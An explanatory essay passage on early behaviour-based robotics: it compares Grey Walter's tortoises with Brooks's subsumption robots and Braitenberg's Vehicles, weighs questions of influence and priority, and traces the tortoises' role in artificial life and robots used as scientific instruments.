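The tortoise and Allen differ most in their hardware. The tortoise has no separate circuit for Pattern O, and while its two tubes are oscillating, no part of the machine produces a response to light. In Allen, Runaway keeps calculating and sending commands while Avoid suppresses them. If Avoid stops working, those commands get through and the robot can still retreat from obstacles. In the tortoise, a failure in either tube would affect several behaviour patterns.

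Even so, parts of the tortoise are separable. Disconnecting the shell switch would remove pattern O and leave the other three. The relay settings also imply that the tortoise would still explore in the dark if relay 2 were stuck off. One could therefore describe it as a machine that explores, with a response to light added first and a response to touch second. But there is no evidence that Walter designed it in this order. To add a fifth pattern, he would have needed either another use for the same two tubes or new tubes and a way to resolve conflicts with the old ones.

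Brooks's six-legged robot Genghis could first stand up, then walk blindly, then adapt to rough ground, and eventually follow people by their body heat. Brooks reports that his team added each ability without changing the existing network. Another of his robots, Herbert, used fifteen behaviours to control an arm that took empty drink cans from people's desks.

The modules that generated Herbert's behaviour did not communicate with each other internally. One lined the robot up with a can, and the arm started moving when its own modules detected that the wheels had stopped. This resembles the feedback loop in the tortoise's mirror dance, which Walter discovered by accident, but Herbert depended on its loop to do a job.

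Squirt, which weighed about 50 grams, was probably the closest of these robots to a tortoise in behaviour. Its lowest layer moved it in a spiral until its light sensor detected darkness, and then it stopped. A second layer used two microphones to locate a noise. After a few minutes of silence, this layer suppressed the first and sent the robot towards where the noise had been. The robot then resumed its search for darkness. A tortoise would have looked for light instead, but the main difference is that Squirt's response to sound was added separately to a finished light-sensing robot.

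### Brooks's verdict on Walter

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks discusses Walter as part of a history of cybernetics. He credits Walter's machines with goal-seeking, learning and homeostasis (keeping an internal quantity within limits). He writes that in complexity and ability they "rank with the purely imaginary ones" in the first half-dozen chapters of *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's book about simple machines. This is high praise for working hardware from three decades earlier, although those chapters describe simpler machines than the later ones do.

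Brooks then gives two reasons why this line of work did not go further. One is that small, self-contained robots were hard to build with vacuum tubes. His own robots support this. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, ran a three-layer subsumption program on a chip with 256 logic gates, which he used to show how little computation the method needed. Even at one vacuum tube per gate, the same program would have required 256 tubes, compared with two in a tortoise.

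Walter also saw the limits of his components. Boden quotes an unpublished manuscript from about 1968 in which Walter imagined using transistors to replace the clumsy tortoise with something more like "a small eager, active and rather intelligent beetle". But transistors had been available for years by then, and one of the 1951 tortoises was converted to use them. So the limits of tubes can't explain why so little followed in the 1960s and 1970s, though they can explain why Walter stopped at two elements in 1949.

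The other reason Brooks gives is that researchers in cybernetics had no way to describe behaviour abstractly at a level below the complete behaviour, "so that an implementation could reflect those simpler components". They tended to treat a machine as a black box and study the relation between its inputs and outputs. Without a division into submodules, it was difficult to build a better machine from the parts of an existing one.

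Walter's operating notes from about 1960 are an obvious reply, because they divide the tortoise's behaviour into the four patterns and explain how these interact. Brooks could hardly have considered them in 1991, since Holland did not publish any of them until 1996. But Walter had already published his simpler scheme of seven modes for two elements in *The Living Brain*, which Brooks cites.

The reply rebuts the claim that Walter could not describe behaviour in parts, but it is weaker against the rest of Brooks's argument. Walter wrote the notes a decade after he designed the tortoise, so they may explain the finished machine rather than record the method he used to create it. The notes were also unpublished, so other engineers could not learn the method from them. Brooks was asking for a description that the hardware could follow part by part. The notes list four patterns, but the circuit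 has two amplifying stages that all four share in different ways. A reader could use the notes to understand a tortoise, but they would be little help in adding a new behaviour.

### Did Walter influence Brooks?

Brooks probably knew about Walter's tortoises long before he built Allen. Jackson reports that Brooks made a noughts-and-crosses machine at the age of 12, using parts from old telephone switchboards. Two years later he tried to build a robotic tortoise from metal ice-cream tubs and salvaged electrical components, but never got it to work. Jackson does not say where he found the idea, but it very likely came from Walter, directly or through someone else's account, because Walter's were the famous robotic tortoises.

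In *W. Grey Walter and his Turtle Robots*, LeBouthillier (1999) writes that Brooks read *The Living Brain* as a child, built his own versions of the machines in it and later drew on Walter's work. This may not conflict with Jackson, since Brooks could have built a tortoise that did not run. But LeBouthillier gives no source, and he makes at least one basic error about the robots, writing that the first ones had a single vacuum tube each. Jackson's account is better evidence because she interviewed Brooks.

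Brooks's later recollections fit her version. In *Rodney Brooks*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he traces his interest in robotics to two children's books, one about electricity and one about "giant brains" and robots, which his mother probably bought in 1962 or 1963. He recalls mostly building robot "brains" because he knew he was not very good at making mechanical things. One was an ice-cube tray in which electric currents gradually formed copper bridges between nails, which let it learn a simple network.

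Brooks's technical papers give little sign of a debt to Walter before 1991. The 1986 paper that introduced subsumption does not mention him, and none of the 32 references in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* is to his work. *Intelligence Without Reason* cites three of Walter's publications, but it appeared in 1991, five years after the architecture. Engineers often leave out early inspirations, so these omissions do not prove that Walter had no influence. Still, Brooks did cite older and more distant sources. In 1986 he referred to research on pigeon navigation, and he credited a 1969 book by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon with the idea that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment. Walter had made a similar point about the tortoises, so it would have been natural to mention him there.

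In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, Brooks begins his account of how he arrived at subsumption with his attempts to move a robot arm without collisions, for which the mathematics was getting out of hand. An insect could fly and navigate with about a hundred thousand neurons, so he concluded that it must be doing something simpler. He worked out the alternative during a month in southern Thailand, where he was staying with his then wife's family and could not speak the language. MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019) dates this to December 1984. He reasoned that evolution could not take an animal apart and rewire it in each generation, so it must have started with quick connections between sensing and action and then added to them.

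That account does not mention Walter. It explains both the direct links between sensing and action, which the tortoises also had, and the layers. The layers are the most distinctive part of subsumption and have no clear model in Walter's circuit. Elsewhere Brooks lists neurobiology, ethology (the study of animal behaviour), psychophysics and sociology as inspirations for the new approach. His boyhood project could have given him a lasting taste for small, complete machines that act in the real world, but the evidence does not show that he got the architecture from Walter.

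There was also little recent work on the tortoises to remind Brooks of them. According to LibreTexts' *Reorientation without Representation*, they essentially disappeared from science for about a quarter of a century, until Holland's search in the 1990s. When Holland demonstrated a replica at MIT in March 2001, he gave a talk titled "Grey Walter's tortoise: a fifty-year-old behavior-based robot?" According to the abstract, which Persing circulated, the talk would analyse "many intriguing similarities" between the tortoise and the robots developed at MIT thirty-five years later. The abstract made a case for Walter's priority but did not claim that the MIT robots were descended from his.

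## Braitenberg's Vehicles and artificial life

Brooks ranked Walter's tortoises with the imaginary machines in *Vehicles* (1984). Its author, Valentino Braitenberg (1926–2011), was an Italian neuroanatomist and a founding director of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany. The book describes fourteen increasingly complex kinds of vehicle and considers how each would behave. The first few are simpler than a tortoise, but a reader may soon want to call them cowardly or aggressive.

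### Four ways to wire a vehicle

Vehicle 1 has one sensor and one motor, and it moves faster the more its sensor detects. If the sensor responds to heat, the vehicle speeds up in hot places and slows down in cold ones. Vehicles 2 and 3 have a sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each of the two rear wheels. Braitenberg varied their wiring in two ways. A sensor can connect to the wheel on its own side or on the opposite side, and a stronger signal can make that wheel turn faster (excitation) or slower (inhibition).

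Suppose a lamp stands ahead of a vehicle and to its left, so that the left sensor reads 3 and the right sensor reads 1. In this example, each wheel's speed equals the reading from the sensor wired to it if the wiring is excitatory, and 4 minus that reading if the wiring is inhibitory. A vehicle turns towards its slower wheel.

| Vehicle | Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turn | Braitenberg's description |
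|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Same side, excitatory | 3 | 1 | Right, away from the lamp | Coward |
| 2b | Crossed, excitatory | 1 | 3 | Left, towards the lamp | Aggressive |
| 3a | Same side, inhibitory | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Left, towards the lamp | Loves the source |
| 3b | Crossed, inhibitory | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Right, away from the lamp | Explorer |

The four wirings produce only two sets of wheel speeds. At this moment 2b and 3a move identically, and so do 2a and 3b. If the readings are L and R, the right wheel of both 2b and 3a turns faster than the left by L − R, whatever the readings are. The two vehicles differ only in their forward speed, which is the average of the two wheels:

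2b: (L + R)/2

3a: 4 − (L + R)/2

In the example both averages are 2. Once the vehicles have turned to face the lamp and moved closer, both sensors might read 3.5. Vehicle 2b then drives at 3.5 and is about to hit the lamp, while 3a has slowed to 0.5 and will stop when the readings reach 4. As the other two vehicles move away from the lamp, 2a slows down in dim surroundings and tends to stay there, while 3b speeds up and may reach another lamp.

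Vehicle 4 is more like a tortoise. Stronger stimulation speeds up its motors to a certain point, then slows them down. Braitenberg suggested that such a vehicle might approach a source, turn away when the stimulus became too strong, then circle back and do it again. Walter had described the tortoise's behaviour around a bright lamp in much the same way.

### Guessing the wiring from outside

Someone who watches Vehicle 2b without knowing its wiring might suppose that it recognises the lamp and decides to attack. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes Braitenberg's lesson that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity. In a review of *Vehicles*, Cosma Shalizi discusses the related law of "uphill analysis and downhill synthesis". It is easier to design a machine with a given behaviour than to work out from behaviour how an unknown machine operates.

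Part of the difficulty is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Vehicles 2b and 3a, for example, briefly behave alike. *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, a page of notes from Brown University, also attributes this point to Braitenberg and adds that it complicates neuroscientists' work.

Walter had similarly argued in 1953 that an observer could identify four of his seven modes by watching, but could discover which element was driving which only by "dissecting out the arrows". An experimenter can dissect Braitenberg's vehicles in this way by covering a sensor. When the left sensor of 2a and 3b is covered so that it reads 0, both vehicles swing left, but for different reasons. In 2a the left wheel stops, and in 3b the right wheel speeds up from 1 to 4. The experimenter thus learns which wheel the left sensor controls and whether it excites or inhibits that wheel.

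Walter warned that observation alone leaves some links undetected, and Braitenberg warned that observers then imagine more machinery than there is. The mirror dance, which looks like self-recognition, is a good example.

Holland credits Walter with building the first robot whose behaviour was a challenge to describe without biological terms. Walter used such terms himself. His list of thirteen attributes for an artificial animal included curiosity, free will and memory, though by Holland's count six of the thirteen belonged to the learning circuit CORA, not to the tortoise. Braitenberg also used words like "love", but he reminded readers that the vehicles contained only what their designers had put in.

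### An imagined vehicle and a real tortoise

Braitenberg's vehicles steer by the difference between the readings of two fixed sensors, whereas Walter's tortoises find a lamp by rotating a single photocell. The vehicles turn smoothly because their wheel speeds can take any value, while the tortoises' relays switch their motors between a few fixed settings.

With the wiring above, 2a and 2b stand still in total darkness and 3a and 3b drive straight ahead at full speed, whereas a tortoise searches in loops. If a lamp is directly in front of 2a, both sensors read the same, so even this "coward" drives straight into it unless something nudges it to one side. The early vehicles also get stuck in corners because they have no sense of touch, while the tortoise has its shell switch.

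Braitenberg could ignore such problems because his vehicles were thought experiments. He did not have to adjust relay contacts or keep batteries charged, and he could imagine machines far more elaborate than anything Walter built. But an imagined machine does only what its author works out it will do, so it cannot surprise him as the mirror dance surprised Walter. Shalizi notes that all of Braitenberg's vehicles could be built and that people had made very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s.

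### Did Braitenberg get the idea from Walter?

*Vehicles* appeared three decades after *The Living Brain*, and some later writers treat the two books as successive works in one tradition. *Robots as Powerful Allies for the Study of Embodied Cognition* (2018) calls Walter the pioneer of robots with direct, reflex-like control and says that Braitenberg "picked up" the approach. It supports this only by citing each man's book.

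Other surveys are more cautious. *Neurorobotics* (Krichmar, 2018) starts its history of robots with brain-like control with the tortoises, followed by *Vehicles* and Brooks. *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* (Chen, Hwu et al., 2020) starts earlier, with a hypothetical "sow-bug" that the psychologist Edward Tolman devised in the late 1930s. Both surveys present the work chronologically, which shows that Walter came before Braitenberg but not that he influenced him.

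There is some evidence the other way. The Bactra Review's *Vehicles*, a note accompanying Shalizi's review, points out that *The Living Brain* is oddly absent from Braitenberg's references. As with Brooks's early papers, this omission is weak evidence by itself.

Braitenberg's own earlier work is another likely source for the vehicles. *Structural aspects of biological cybernetics* (van Hemmen, Schüz and Aertsen, 2014) lists his 1965 article "Taxis, Kinesis and Decussation". A taxis is movement towards or away from a stimulus, a kinesis is a change in speed or activity without steering, and a decussation is a crossing of nerve fibres from one side of the body to the other. Vehicle 1 shows kinesis, vehicles 2 and 3 show taxis, and the difference between 2a and 2b is a decussation. Braitenberg was therefore probably working on the main ideas of the early vehicles, as questions about animals,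 nineteen years before the book. The tortoise could not have given him the crossed wiring, because it has only one light sensor.

Braitenberg's interest in cybernetics had other origins. Van Hemmen and colleagues report that the books of Norbert Wiener and the information theorist Claude Shannon struck him "like a thunderbolt", and that he met Wiener and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch during a stay at Yale. Boccignone's *Struttura, informazione, modelli* (2014) places Braitenberg's thinking close to that of the British cyberneticist Donald MacKay, and connects the vehicles with Braitenberg's research on how flies land, which treated perception and action as parts of a single loop.

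All three men knew Walter or his circle. Wiener had visited him in Bristol, and McCulloch was the Ratio Club's first speaker. According to Boden, MacKay and John Bates thought of the club on a train after visiting Walter. In 1967 Braitenberg published an article on the use of theories, models and "cybernetical toys" in brain research. That phrase would fit the tortoises well, so he had very likely heard of them, although none of these accounts quotes him on Walter. He was an invited speaker for the 2002 workshop on Walter's legacy, eighteen years after *Vehicles*. The tortoises may have encouraged him to think about simple machines, but his study of animals better explains the vehicles' wiring.

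### Who pioneered "real" artificial life?

Braitenberg took part in artificial life research almost from its start as an organised field. He contributed "Some Types of Movements" to the 1988 proceedings of a workshop on the synthesis and simulation of living systems, edited by the computer scientist Christopher Langton. Walter was dead by then, but Holland made the case for including him in the field with a paper for the fifth Artificial Life workshop, "Grey Walter: The Pioneer of Real Artificial Life".

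"Real" here means physical rather than simulated. Much artificial life research is done entirely on computers, and Chen and colleagues note that its agents need neither a body nor an artificial brain. Walter's tortoises had to cope with furniture, slopes and failing batteries. His aim was also close to that of the later field. He wrote in *The Living Brain* that he wanted to learn about life "by imitation as well as observation of living things", and his first article on the tortoises was called "An Imitation of Life".

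Walter did not build the first machine with lifelike responses to light. Boden describes Philidog, a French robot dog shown at a 1929 exhibition in Paris, which followed an electric torch until the light came too near its nose, then barked. Walter's tortoises behaved similarly around a lamp. The case for Walter depends on his purpose, since he was testing an idea about nervous systems, whereas Philidog was meant to entertain visitors.

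Boden objects to Holland's title because W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and fellow member of the Ratio Club, arguably has an equal right to it. In 1948 Ashby built the Homeostat, a machine with four linked units, each with a needle that the other units could deflect. If a needle moved out of its permitted range, a switch changed that unit's connections at random, and the changes continued until the whole machine settled.

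Ashby's Homeostat was a physical machine, at least as early as the tortoises and just as serious in purpose. Which looks more alive depends on the feature one has in mind. A tortoise moves about and finds things, but its wiring is fixed apart from the temporary connection that the shell switch makes. The stationary Homeostat can reorganise itself after a disturbance, which a tortoise cannot do. Boden's objection therefore seems fair, and Holland has a stronger case if he limits the claim to mobile robots.

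### Why scientists dismissed the tortoises as toys

Boden gives several explanations for the tortoises' lack of immediate influence. She writes that for nearly thirty years most professional scientists regarded them as amusing gadgets of little scientific importance.

She attributes this partly to publicity, which irritated even some members of the Ratio Club. Walter appeared on BBC programmes, and at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science a tortoise amused the audience by pursuing women's legs, presumably because their nylon stockings reflected the light. He also encouraged the idea that the machines were toys. Holland reproduces a newspaper report in which Walter suggests that they might be in Christmas stockings in 1950. The report adds that they could climb stairs and give an electric shock if disturbed, and quotes him on his "hobby of making toys with brains".

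Another of Boden's reasons is that Walter never explained the theoretical implications at length. Books that his father had drafted from notes were not enough to win the respect of Walter's colleagues. The lack of a full explanation probably mattered more than the publicity, because a sceptical scientist who ignored the newspapers still could not have found one in print. Like Brooks, Boden thinks the electronics of the time were too primitive for others to develop the ideas.

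One exception was the French writer Pierre de Latil, who called the tortoises revolutionary in 1953 and discussed their implications at length. Another was A. J. Angyan, whom Boden describes as a follower of Walter. His work is a clear but small example of Walter's influence. Angyan built tortoises that responded to various combinations of lamp, flute and whistle. He called the design *Machina reproducatrix* and published his account in 1959 in the proceedings of a symposium at Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

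More often, Walter had an idea early and nobody developed it at the time. In about 1953 he built IRMA, the Innate Releasing Mechanism Analogue. It modelled a concept from the study of animal behaviour, an inborn tendency to respond in a particular way to a particular stimulus. He was especially interested in stimuli from other robots, because these might allow machines to coordinate their actions. Boden says researchers largely forgot this work and returned to the subject only decades later.

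In her view, Walter would be much less prominent in cognitive science today without the robotics of the late twentieth century. If she is right, much of his present reputation comes from later robots that made his own look important, and this would be true even if their designers had taken nothing from him.

### The tortoises return to research

The recovery of No. 6 gave artificial life researchers a working example to examine. In 1995 the University of the West of England team took its replicas, Ninja and Amy, to the artificial life conference in Granada and showed them to people who were building similar robots. The team also used the replicas for teaching and for formal analysis of the tortoises' behaviour. Holland's paper on "real" artificial life followed in 1996.

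By 2002 the subject was large enough for an international workshop on Walter's legacy, which carried the names of two British research councils, one for engineering and one for biology.

Holland's work has since shaped how others tell the history. Chen and colleagues cite him rather than Walter when they describe the tortoises. *On Artificial Life and Emergent Computation in Physical Substrates* (2020) presents the tortoises as an early effort in artificial life, although it dates them to 1950, the year of Walter's first *Scientific American* article.

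### Robots as scientific instruments

Walter's method of building a machine to test an idea about animals is now well established. *Going Beyond the "Synthetic Method"* (Datteri, Chaminade and Romano, 2022) sets out its usual steps. Researchers propose a mechanism that might explain an animal's behaviour, build a robot that uses it, and compare the robot with the animal. In one study, a robot bat scanned with its sonar and compared the loudness of echoes at its two ears. It did not locate objects well, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis, in its original form, that bats rely on this mechanism.

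A success would have been harder to interpret, because a robot and an animal could behave alike and still work differently, as Vehicles 2b and 3a show. The tortoises have a further limitation, because Walter did not compare them with any particular species. Datteri and colleagues also describe a newer approach, in which researchers place a robot among people or animals to study how they react to it.

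Alan Winfield's *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) names the tortoises as the best-known early example of robots built as scientific instruments, then discusses experiments in which robots evolve. In one, the biologist John Long and his team tested whether backbones evolved in early fish because a stiffer body swims better. Their robot, Tadro, had a flapping tail and a single light sensor that controlled how far the tail turned.

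Three Tadros at a time swam towards a light in a tank and circled it. The team scored them on speed, time to reach the light, closeness of the orbit and steadiness. Each Tadro's "genes" set the length and flexibility of its tail. The team combined and mutated the genes of the better swimmers, then made the next generation's tails by hand from gelatine. After ten generations, the results supported the view that a stiffer tail produces more thrust and faster steady swimming. Tadro's light-seeking resembles that of Walter's tortoises, but the team used it only to measure how well the tails worked.

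Braitenberg's vehicles are also still used, partly because they are easy to simulate. In *The Open Dynamics of Braitenberg Vehicles* (2024), the philosopher Jeff Yoshimi and the mathematician Scott Hotton analyse the paths the vehicles can follow, including spirals and meandering routes. UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* (2024) reports that they spent ten years on the book and confirmed and extended Braitenberg's ideas. They treat each vehicle as an open system, meaning its behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its wiring.

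Other researchers have added abilities that the early vehicles lack. *Perceptual Distortions and Autonomous Representation Learning in a Minimal Robotic System* (2025) describes a robot with sixteen distance sensors and a compass that learns to navigate a simple environment. In *Go Big or Go Home* (2026), simulated robots avoid a predator until conditions favour attacking it as a group, as birds do when they mob a hawk. The robots in effect switch between Braitenberg's "fear" and "aggression", which requires a way to choose between them that Vehicles 2a and 2b do not have.

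*Berkeley and Heiserman as an Unexhausted Architecture for Embodied Machine Intelligence* (2026) discusses the tortoises while reassessing the ideas of the American computing pioneer Edmund Berkeley. It argues that Walter physically demonstrated an idea Berkeley often argued for in conceptual terms, that intelligence can appear in well-organized sensing and movement without abstract reasoning. The paper values the tortoises as "hardware on the floor", a working example that keeps the argument about embodied intelligence from becoming too abstract.
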